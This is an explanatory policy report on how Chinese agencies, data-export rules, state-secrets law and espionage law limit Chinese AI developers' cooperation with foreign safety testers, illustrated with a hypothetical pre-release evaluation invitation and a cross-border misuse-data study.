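# Chinese legal and political limits on AI companies' engagement with foreign counterparts

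## What counts as engagement abroad, and who in China can stop it?

Chinese companies make some of the world's most widely used AI models, and they need official permission, or at least tolerance, for much of what they might want to do with foreigners. Published laws set some of the limits, and officials convey others privately as advice. Both affect whether a Chinese developer can work with foreign laboratories, regulators, and government institutes that test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

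One such test took place in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.) On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an assessment of how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and it bases its overall estimate of cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. It does not mention any cooperation by Moonshot.

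Western developers often let the British testers in sooner. The institute examines leading systems both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from a Washington think tank, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have shared models ahead of release. Suppose the institute invited Moonshot to do the same with its next model. The invitation is imaginary, but it makes the problem easy to see, because accepting it could involve seven separate acts:

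1. attending a meeting, in London or Beijing, to plan the test;
2. signing a commitment, for instance to fix what the testers find;
3. describing methods, such as how Moonshot trained the model and what safeguards it built;
4. sharing the results of Moonshot's own safety tests;
5. sharing user data, such as logs of people trying to misuse an earlier model;
6. giving the testers online access to the unreleased model;
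7. handing over the model weights.

Even the mildest of these is less routine than it sounds. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. The state news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), names four invited speakers: the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Neither Chinese company appears. That doesn't prove they stayed away, and if they did, the reason is not public.

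The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu, among the signatories of an international set of voluntary safety commitments that most leading Western companies had joined. Chinese companies also publish few safety test results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies and could match a published safety result to 31 of them. Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The figures also cover results published anywhere, so they are weak evidence that the law stops companies from sharing results with foreigners in particular.

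DeepSeek, Moonshot's better-known rival, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval before the company releases a model's weights, even if the model has already been cleared for online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the technical reason, which is that the safety filters run on DeepSeek's servers and are not included in a download. A tester with the weights can therefore study the model without those filters for as long as they like, while a tester with an online account sees only what the developer's server lets through and can lose the account.

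Chinese export policy also appears to distinguish between using a Chinese model and transferring the technology. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Beijing wants more oversight of transferring the technology or installing it on servers overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

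### The companies

DeepSeek became famous with its R1 model in early 2025. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) summarises press reports that it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from the internet group Tencent. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series. Its GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Moonshot is backed by Alibaba, among others, according to The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi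 K3's weights and a technical report after the July test. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, offers its models in China and abroad.

Chinese AI companies are mostly private. State-backed funds have invested in some, but the government does not run them as it runs a state-owned bank or oil company. To stop one from dealing with a foreign counterpart, it has to use regulation, licensing or persuasion.

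### The agencies

Moonshot would have to ask the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about the user logs. The CAC regulates internet services, data transfers abroad and public generative AI services. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces its rise to the years from 2020 to 2022, when it grew from a manager of online content into the country's dominant technology regulator. AI companies must register generative AI services with the CAC before offering them to the Chinese public, and 988 had been registered by July 2026, according to *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026). Developers deal with officials at two levels because they file their algorithms with the central CAC and their generative AI services with its provincial offices, according to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

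The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is responsible for controlling the export of the weights, and perhaps of the description of methods. It and the Ministry of Science and Technology manage the export catalogue, which lists technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. MOFCOM also led meetings in mid-2026 at which officials and companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the ministry did not comment.

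Officials of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also attended those meetings. The NDRC houses the office for security review of foreign investment, and it used that power in April 2026 to order the American company Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up Manus. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but they never announced this, and Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, could not confirm how the coordination works. People in China told Sheehan that the NDRC also oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, a grouping of existing institutions that Beijing presents abroad as its nearest equivalent to a safety institute. A British tester might well approach the association first, but it is far from clear that the association has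 the power to approve a request on its own.

Two further bodies could object to almost any of the seven acts. The Ministry of State Security is China's main intelligence service and also hunts for spies at home. Sheehan notes that it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, the subject foreign institutes most want to test. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees how state bodies and companies classify and guard official secrets.

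City and provincial governments matter more than their rank suggests. Singer and Sheehan describe them competing to become AI hubs with research parks and generous subsidies, and a company that has taken a city's money will listen to that city's officials. In March 2025, officials in the technology centres of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States.

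So no single agency could approve everything in Moonshot's hypothetical invitation. Even if the CAC cleared the user data, MOFCOM could still block the weights. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which leads China's AI diplomacy, might welcome the exercise but could not authorise the sharing of either.

The Communist Party sits above all these agencies. Its leaders set direction through commissions, and several agencies double as a commission's office. The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, once chaired by Xi Jinping and now by his chief of staff, Cai Qi. The Ministry of Science and Technology hosts the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. The NDRC has ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, its former head, who runs the office of the Party's commission on finance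 and the economy. State organisations also have internal Party committees. Sheehan says the agencies write nearly all of the AI regulations, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval. Sheehan also warns that outsiders can see little of the fights over authority between them, and calls parts of this account informed speculation.

### From law to a word of advice

Chinese legal rules are ranked, and a lower rule must not contradict a higher one. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) puts the constitution first, followed by laws, then the administrative regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet), and then ministries' departmental rules and local legislation, which rank equally. The National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its standing committee passes laws, such as the Data Security Law, which limits what data may leave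 the country. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) lists ministries and commissions among the bodies that can issue binding departmental rules. These rules are supposed to carry out higher-ranking measures, and under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a ministry cannot add to people's obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

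The title of a Chinese legal document is a poor guide to its rank. As the Library of Congress (2014) explains, "measures" and "provisions" may be State Council regulations or departmental rules, depending on who issued them. They may also be "normative documents", which agencies issue in large numbers and which rank below formal rules. Technical standards add another layer. China has no single AI statute. Regulators have preferred to write a narrow rule for each new technology or risk, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information underlie these rules.

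A draft rule normally binds nobody and can change a good deal before it is final. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Singer and Sheehan recount that scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was softer. However, since 16 October 2026 companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting technologies that so far appear only in a draft of the export catalogue.

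Informal guidance, which has no legal rank, consists of unpublished instructions or advice from officials to a company, often oral and with no stated legal basis. The travel warnings of March 2025 are an example. Nover (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, found no official ban but said officials had advised AI leaders not to travel. The officials reportedly feared that experts might reveal details of China's progress, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. Outsiders cannot read the advice or check whom it covers, and companies have no formal decision to appeal.

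Private firms seem to follow official advice that has no legal force mostly because the officials giving it also control registrations, licences and subsidies. Companies also remember the crackdown that began in 2020. During it, as Singer and Sheehan recount, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state entities took board seats at some technology companies.

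Governments outside China also pressure companies. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*.

Broad wording in the published security rules has a similar effect to informal guidance. "Important data", which needs a CAC security assessment before it goes abroad, means data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A cautious official could decide that this covers records of a model helping someone break into a power company's network, while a more relaxed official could decide that it doesn't. This flexibility lets regulators keep up with a technology that moves faster than legislation, but it also gives a company's lawyer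 good reason to ask first or decline the invitation. By contrast, Singer and Sheehan judge that the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" in the CAC's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms is too vague to enforce.

In October 2026, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two developers had received state approval, while *China won’t stop its AI from going global* described the same event as completing a registration. Both relied on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV. The account also assured AI companies that they could continue commercialisation "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). A social media post can help companies guess the official mood, but it is not a legal rule at any level.

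Set against the seven acts, the rules line up roughly as follows.

| Act | Rule that may reach it | Who decides | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a meeting | Travel approval; exit bans (orders that stop a named person from leaving China) | Employers, local officials, security agencies | Exit bans rest on law; press reports are the main source on travel approval for private firms |
| Signing a commitment | No specific published rule; informal guidance | Any agency with a hold on the company | Unpublished |
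| Describing methods | State secrets law; export catalogue | Secrecy administration; MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology | In force; new AI entries in the catalogue still in draft |
| Sharing test results | State secrets law; Data Security Law; rules on software vulnerabilities | Secrecy administration; CAC and other ministries | In force |
| Sharing user data | Personal Information Protection Law; Data Security Law | CAC | In force |
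| Giving online access | Possible limits on the most advanced models | MOFCOM | Under discussion in mid-2026, according to unnamed sources; outside the draft export controls, according to Yuyuan Tantian |
| Handing over weights | Export catalogue; interim registration | MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Registration in force since 16 October 2026; new AI entries in the catalogue still in draft |

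## What data may a Chinese AI developer send abroad?

A Chinese AI developer can send most kinds of data abroad without asking the data regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Only personal information and "important data" need special handling. In April 2025 the CAC wrote that everything else can, in principle, flow freely across the border, according to a translation in *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, from the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. But the records that safety researchers most want to share, such as chats in which people try to misuse a model, usually contain personal information, and some also contain material that an official could classify as important data.

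### Three laws and five classes of data

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, regulates anyone who runs a network. It imposes its strictest duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure", meaning systems in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could severely endanger the country. Under Article 39 of the amended law (as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), these operators must store personal information and important data in China, and must pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. A chatbot start-up is probably not such an operator, but a large cloud company or some of the start-up's customers might be.

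The Data Security Law (2021) covers all data and grades it by the harm that a leak could do. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL, 2021) covers information about people. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, implements both laws and the Cybersecurity Law. Of the three laws, PIPL carries the largest fines. The numerical thresholds come from a lower-ranking document, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), which took effect on 22 March 2024.

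Those provisions loosened the rules considerably. Under the CAC's 2022 assessment measures, any company that handled the personal information of a million people needed an assessment before it exported anyone's, which would have included the developer of every popular chatbot. Since March 2024 the CAC has counted only the people whose data a company sends out of China, rather than everyone whose data it holds.

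Together the laws create five classes of data:

- Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. The State Council's regulation leaves it to separate state rules, and the published export rules offer no route for it.
- Important data, whose leak could harm national security or the economy, comes from a particular field, group or region, or has a certain precision and scale. The official definition also covers direct threats to social stability and public health.
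- Personal information is anything about an identified or identifiable person. Properly anonymised data doesn't count.
- Sensitive personal information includes biometrics, religious belief, health, financial accounts, a person's movements, and anything about a child under 14.
- General data is everything else, such as a model's scores on a public benchmark or attack prompts that the developer's own staff made up.

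A file can belong to several of these classes, and a very large collection of personal information can become important data through its size alone. The company has to follow the rules for the strictest class that applies.

### Three routes out

The security assessment is the only one of the three routes in which the central CAC decides whether the data may leave. The company must first do its own assessment, which covers why the transfer is necessary, how much data is involved and how sensitive it is, the risks to the country and to individuals, and whether the foreign recipient can keep the data safe. It then applies to the central CAC through the provincial office. When the system began, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2022) explained that it can approve the transfer, refuse it, or find that no assessment is needed. A company that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to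 ask for a second review, whose result is final.

An approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it for another three. It covers only the purpose, scope, type and amount of data stated in the application. A developer with approval to send fraud-related chats to one university could not use that approval to send chats about hacking to a different institute.

The CAC also assesses whether the transfer is necessary, including the activity it serves, the number of people affected and the items of data about each person. A developer sharing chat transcripts, for example, would have to explain why its partner needs 50,000 rather than 5,000, and why each must include the time and city of the chat.

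The second route is a standard contract written by the CAC. The exporter signs it with the foreign recipient and files it with the regulator. The contract sets out the purpose and scope of the transfer and each side's responsibilities, according to Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024). This route is less demanding than an assessment, but a foreign government institute may be reluctant to sign a contract that a Chinese regulator drafted.

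The third route is certification, in which a specialised body checks how a company protects personal information and certifies its transfers. The current rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for the Authentication of Personal Information Exported Abroad*. The CAC has said that either the Chinese exporter or the foreign recipient can hold the certificate, and that a certified multinational group can move data among its companies without signing a contract for each country. Certification therefore suits a company that regularly exports data better than two laboratories planning a single study.

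The thresholds are as follows.

| What leaves China, counting from 1 January of the current year | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of the three routes |
| Personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Personal information on 1 million people or more, none of it sensitive | CAC security assessment |
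| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | CAC security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | CAC security assessment |
| Any personal information or important data from a critical infrastructure operator | CAC security assessment, unless an exemption applies |

The running total covers the whole company. If the marketing department has already sent 80,000 customers' details abroad this year, the safety team can send the details of fewer than 20,000 more people before it needs a contract. The national rules set no minimum for sensitive information, so sending even one person's medical history abroad requires a contract or certification unless an exemption applies.

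Later changes have not altered these figures. China Briefing, a publisher of business guides, gave the same assessment thresholds in July 2026 in *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). That month the CAC also answered three common questions about transfers, which MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) interprets as an effort to make the existing system more predictable. Since 1 September, companies that handle fewer than 100,000 people's information have had simpler notice and consent duties, as the lawyer Li (2026) explained beforehand in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A developer with a popular chatbot handles far too many people's information to qualify. Draft rules from August would require the largest companies to register and set up an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI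 Processors* (2026).

### What researchers can send without a filing

Article 3 of the March 2024 provisions matters most for research. It covers data that a company collects or generates in activities such as international trade, manufacturing, marketing and academic cooperation. If the data contains no personal information and no important data, the company needs no assessment, contract or certificate. A Chinese and a foreign laboratory could therefore exchange benchmark results, made-up test prompts and error rates, as long as none of it counts as important data. The provisions don't define academic cooperation, but the definition matters less because ordinary data from a commercial partnership would be exempt too.

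Article 4 could be even more useful to a developer with customers abroad. It exempts personal information that a company collects outside China, processes in China and sends out again, provided the company adds no personal information or important data from inside China during processing. MiniMax, for instance, could in principle build a misuse study entirely from its foreign users' chats and avoid the Chinese export routes, though it would still have to obey privacy law in those users' countries.

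Article 5 contains narrower exemptions. A company may send personal information abroad when this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, such as a visa application or flight booking, for managing its own employees under lawful workplace rules, or for protecting someone's life, health or property in an emergency. These exemptions would help a developer send an engineer to a conference, but they don't cover sending users' chats abroad for research.

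The provisions also protect companies that don't know whether their data is important. Under Article 2, a company doesn't have to seek an assessment for important data unless a government department or region has notified it or publicly announced that the data is important. The State Council repeated the rule in Article 37 of its 2024 regulation, which gives it a firmer legal footing. On paper, officials are therefore responsible for identifying important data. If nobody has designated the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as important, the developer may treat them as ordinary data.

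These exemptions do not override other laws. Beijing's management measures for data exports still require technical information subject to export control to comply with export control law. The State Council's regulation likewise keeps state secrets and work secrets under the secrecy rules. If the foreign recipient is a court or a law enforcement agency, Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires separate approval.

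The exemptions also don't remove a company's duties to the people whose data it transfers. Article 10 of the provisions requires the company to tell them about the transfer, obtain their separate consent where the law calls for it, and assess the effect on their privacy. Separate consent means that a person agrees specifically to the transfer, so accepting general terms of service isn't enough.

### How does anyone know what is important?

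A national coordination body organizes the identification of important data, and each ministry and region then draws up a catalogue for its own field. Companies must identify and declare data that might qualify. If officials confirm that it does, they must tell the company or announce it publicly. An appendix to the national standard GB/T 43697-2024 covers how to identify important data.

For years this left companies with little guidance. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the "negative lists" from China's free trade zones the clearest guidance so far. Companies in a zone must still use one of the three routes to export data on its negative list, but are free to export the rest. Beijing's list now covers the whole city and nine sectors, including AI, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*.

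The AI section shows why lawyers remain nervous. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 negative list for data exports (*中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*) has two entries for important data in AI. One covers "high-value sensitive data" related to the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, data about foundation models, and test data. The other covers text, images and audio whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A developer's unpublished results from a hacking test might fit the first entry, and transcripts of people planning attacks might fit the second.

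That weakens the protection in Article 2. A developer can rely on the article only if no authority has publicly listed the data as important, and Beijing has now published categories broad enough to cover a good deal of safety research. It is unclear from the list whether "test data" means every evaluation score or only results that would help a competitor copy the model. The narrower reading is the reasonable one because the entry is limited to high-value and sensitive data, but a company's lawyer can't be sure that an official will agree.

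A collection of personal information can also count as important data because of its size. Beijing's guidance for identifying important data, an annex to the management measures, sets the threshold at 10 million people for ordinary personal information and 1 million for sensitive information. The sensitive threshold drops to 100,000 for collections that include bank, insurance or registered accounts, or medical treatment data. Shanghai uses similar figures, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). A popular chatbot could easily exceed these thresholds. It is unclear from the guidance whether a small sample from an important collection is itself important. Treating it as important would be odd, because every transfer by a large platform would then need a full assessment, and the thresholds for personal information would be irrelevant to the companies that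 use them most.

What a developer may send abroad also depends on its location. Shanghai's list covers reinsurance, shipping, commercial trade and meteorology, but not AI. The CAC lets one zone adopt another's list for the same field, so Shanghai could adopt Beijing's AI section.

The CAC says the system lets companies send the data they need while the state checks what could affect national security or the public. Its figures partly support this. By March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, and it had refused seven of those. The 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 of them, or 64 percent. So important data can leave China, and most applicants get approval for at least some of it. But the figures cover only companies that applied, not those that dropped a project after first consulting their lawyers. A 64 percent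 approval rate is also low enough to deter a company with no commercial reason to apply.

That last point applies especially to safety research. A developer loses very little by turning down a joint study of misuse, so it has less reason to do the paperwork than a car maker that would lose money if it couldn't send engineering data to its foreign factory.

### An example with 50,000 chats

Suppose a Beijing developer wants to send a foreign university 50,000 text chats so that researchers there can study how people try to misuse the developer's model. Each chat comes from a different user in China. The developer is not a critical infrastructure operator and has exported no other personal information this year.

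The chats are personal information if they include account names or phone numbers. They may still be personal information without those fields, because people type their names, employers and addresses into chatbots. The developer must also count people rather than chats. If 5,000 users had produced all 50,000 chats, the total would be nearer 5,000, though other people identified in the messages could raise it.

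If none of the chats contains sensitive or important data, the developer needs none of the three routes, because 50,000 people is below the 100,000 threshold. It still has to give notice, assess the privacy effects and, unless the PIPL gives it another legal basis, obtain separate consent. Getting consent may be the hardest part, because someone who asked a chatbot for help with a phishing email has little reason to let a foreign university read the conversation.

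More realistically, some users would have revealed something sensitive. If 2,000 did, the developer needs a standard contract or certification to send all 50,000 chats. It could instead remove those 2,000 chats and send the other 48,000 without either.

**Health data.** If all 50,000 chats contain health information, the export is five times the national threshold for sensitive data, and the developer needs a CAC security assessment. Beijing's list raises that threshold to 100,000 people for text that a company exports for model training, algorithm development or product testing. From 10,000 people up to that limit, a contract or certification is enough. Voice recordings from the same 50,000 people would still need an assessment, because the list sets the limit for audio and images at 50,000.

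Whether a misuse study qualifies for the more generous rule depends on how the university will use the chats. The list applies to training data, which it defines as samples used to train a machine learning model. If the university will use the chats to train a program that detects misuse, the developer has a good case. If the researchers will only read and categorise them, officials could decide that the rule doesn't cover the study, and the 10,000 threshold would apply again.

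Before sending data abroad, a Chinese AI developer has to file an application and a letter of commitment with its district authorities. The authorities have 10 working days to review the documents before they go to the city's departments, including the state security bureau. A completed filing is valid for three years.

**Anonymised chats.** If the developer anonymises the chats, they stop being personal information. If they also contain no important data, the developer can send them to the university under the academic cooperation exemption without using any of the three routes. The Cybersecurity Law requires that nobody can identify the person from the anonymised data or restore the identifying details. Replacing each name with a number fails that test if the developer keeps the key. Free text is especially hard to anonymise, because a user who describes an unusual job in a small town may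 be identifiable without a name.

Anonymising data also doesn't lift the restrictions on important data. Chats about breaking into a power company's network, for example, could count as important data no matter who typed them. Misuse researchers most want to see chats like these, but the developer would have to remove them or ask the CAC before sending the data abroad.

**Chats from a government client.** If the chats come from a city government that uses the model to draft documents, the number of people hardly matters. Article 16 of the State Council's regulation bars a company that serves a state body or a critical infrastructure operator from accessing, keeping or passing on the client's data without its consent. Beijing's guidance also lists records on government and military-industry clients as an example of important data, so the developer might need a CAC assessment even with the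 client's consent. Some chats could also contain state secrets or work secrets. The developer should therefore leave government chats out of the study.

### Penalties

Under the PIPL, regulators first respond to an ordinary violation with a warning, an order to correct it and confiscation of any illegal income. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million, about $148,000. In serious cases, the maximum fine is RMB 50 million or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

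The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* sets fines of up to RMB 1 million for exporting important data illegally, or up to RMB 10 million in serious cases. Breaking the rules on core data in a way that harms national security carries a fine of RMB 2 million to RMB 10 million and can lead to prosecution. The State Council's regulation adds fines of up to RMB 1 million for misusing a government client's data and up to RMB 2 million for failures such as skipping the risk assessment before sharing important data. It also lets officials fine the responsible managers personally, though first-time offenders who cause little harm and correct the problem quickly can expect leniency. Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the amended Cybersecurity Law raised penalties further from January 2026 and extended the law's reach abroad.

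For years regulators rarely used these powers on data exports. But in June 2026, the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced a fine of RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) against the travel company Ctrip for sending personal information abroad without the required assessment. China Briefing calls it the highest fine so far under the cross-border rules. The regulator never said which data Ctrip had sent or to whom, so other companies can learn little from the case except that they risk being fined too.

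Earlier Shanghai cases involved a luxury brand that sent customer data to its foreign headquarters and a property manager that received only a warning and an order to correct the problem, according to DLA Piper (2026). None of these cases involved an AI developer or a research project. DLA Piper suspects that other provinces have punished companies without publishing the cases.

For serious violations of the State Council's regulation, including misuse of a government client's data, the same articles that provide for the fine also allow officials to suspend the relevant business or revoke a company's licence. An AI developer may worry more about these penalties than about the fine, since a chatbot company could withstand a fine the size of Ctrip's far more easily than a few months offline.

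## When does information about AI become secret?

A Chinese AI developer's information becomes a state secret only if an official with the power to classify it has done so, or if the developer produced it while working with something already classified. Most of what a private company knows about its own models is therefore not a state secret. But Chinese law also protects "work secrets", and it punishes people for giving foreigners "intelligence" or other material related to national security. These categories are defined much more vaguely, and a mistake can lead to prison.

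### Who can classify information?

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), whose revised form took effect on 1 May 2024, defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. The law lists seven fields in which secrets arise, including defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, and criminal and security investigations. The seventh covers anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection decides to add.

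AI could fit into most of these fields, but that alone doesn't make it secret. To classify information, an official normally has to find the specific item in a catalogue, which the secrecy administration draws up alone or with the responsible ministry. Under the administration's *Provisions on the Classification of State Secrets* (2025), each catalogue gives an item's secrecy level, how long it stays secret, who may know it and what rank of body produces it. The catalogues circulate only within "a relevant range", and a catalogue can itself be secret, so an ordinary developer may not be able to check whether, say, a certain kind of hacking test is listed.

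| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum period | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and larger cities' bodies |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and larger cities' bodies |

Anyone else needs written authorisation to classify new information, and few chatbot companies would qualify for it. An organisation can apply if it has produced an average of at least six secret items a year over the past three years. An agency can also authorise a contractor to classify specific matters.

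"Derivative" classification, which applies when someone summarises, compiles or elaborates on an existing secret, requires no authorisation. For example, if the army gives a developer classified requirements for a model and the developer writes a test report that spells them out, it must classify the report at the same level as the requirements.

The 2025 provisions also bar officials from classifying trade secrets, work secrets, private personal matters, information that is already lawfully public, and information whose spread can no longer be controlled. This is probably a private developer's best protection, but the provisions don't settle whether officials can classify a new training method that is commercially valuable and also matters to national security.

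Harmless pieces of data can also become secret when combined. If a combined dataset is precise or large enough that its leak could harm national security, the organisation handling it must protect it and ask the central ministry in charge of that field for a decision, even if no catalogue mentions it.

### How does a private company come to hold secrets?

A private developer usually acquires secrets by working for the state. A ministry might want a model on its classified network, a military institute might pay for research, or a state laboratory might share files from a joint project. The State Council's 2024 regulations implementing the law require the client to set the level of secrecy, sign a secrecy agreement with the company and supervise the work throughout. The company must have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and no leak in the past year, and normally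 assign only Chinese nationals to the work.

Companies also need a secrecy licence for some work, including weapons research and the integration of classified information systems. Installing a model on a ministry's classified network would probably count as systems integration. A licensed company can't subcontract the work to an unlicensed one, and it can lose its licence if it fails to report a leak within 24 hours.

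A classified contract can also affect a company's unrelated foreign dealings. State bodies and organisations that handle secrets must review information, item by item, before they make it public. A developer with one classified army contract may therefore need a secrecy officer to review its safety reports before publication, even if they have nothing to do with the army.

The heaviest duties fall on people in secret posts, whom the law grades as core, important or ordinary. They are vetted and trained before they start, and sign a pledge. They need approval to go abroad. Their employer's personnel and secrecy offices first give an opinion, and the approving authority must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Those who travel must take secrecy training and report on their time abroad.

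When staff who handle state secrets leave the job, they enter a "declassification period", during which the state restricts their foreign travel and where they can work. The length of this period usually depends on the level of the secrets and the sensitivity of the post, according to Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* The duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends. The law promises compensation to staff whose rights are harmed by these limits.

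If 20 of a company's 500 engineers work on a classified contract, these travel rules cover only those 20. The travel approvals reportedly required for AI staff with no formal secrecy status need another basis.

The law allows state bodies and their contractors to give secrets to foreigners in some cases. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 version required approval from a central or provincial department and a secrecy agreement with the recipient. For such disclosures, the 2024 version refers only to "relevant state provisions", but the implementing regulations require a review, a secrecy agreement and supervision. A foreign safety institute that accepted those terms would find it hard to publish anything it learned.

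### Why are work secrets so hard to pin down?

Work secrets are unclassified information that state bodies produce or obtain in their work and that could have "adverse effects if leaked", in Geotechnopolit's translation. Examples might include a city's unpublished plan for using AI in its schools, or a regulator's notes from a meeting with developers.

The October 2023 draft of the law covered leaks that would obstruct an agency's normal work or adversely affect national security or the public interest. In the final text, lawmakers replaced this with "certain adverse effects", which doesn't specify what the leak must harm, and left the details to separate rules. The implementing regulations then required central agencies to list the work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration.

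Information can also become a work secret after it stops being a state secret. Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since 1 February 2026, require officials to designate a declassified matter as a work secret if it meets the test, and bar anyone from publishing it without the original agency's consent.

In *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), the law firm WilmerHale objects that the law's ambiguity leaves officials a lot of discretion. Geotechnopolit defends the category of work secrets, pointing out that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep them, that the United States has its own "controlled unclassified information", and that the duties fall mainly on state bodies and their staff. However, it concedes that the wording created a more ambiguous area, and that businesses may find it harder to get information from the government through normal channels.

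Developers are more likely to have trouble with work secrets. If officials ask a company to comment on a draft testing standard, the company can't tell from the law whether it may show the draft to a foreign laboratory. The penalties in the implementing regulations are disciplinary and aimed at the officials responsible, so an engineer who passes on a work secret doesn't automatically commit a crime. The company may still lose an official's trust, however, and the espionage rules could apply if the information bears on national security.

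### What counts as espionage?

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), often called the Anti-Espionage Law, has applied in its current form since 1 July 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury, espionage under the law includes illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, and other documents, data or materials related to national security. The recipient could be a foreign university or government testing institute, not only a spy agency.

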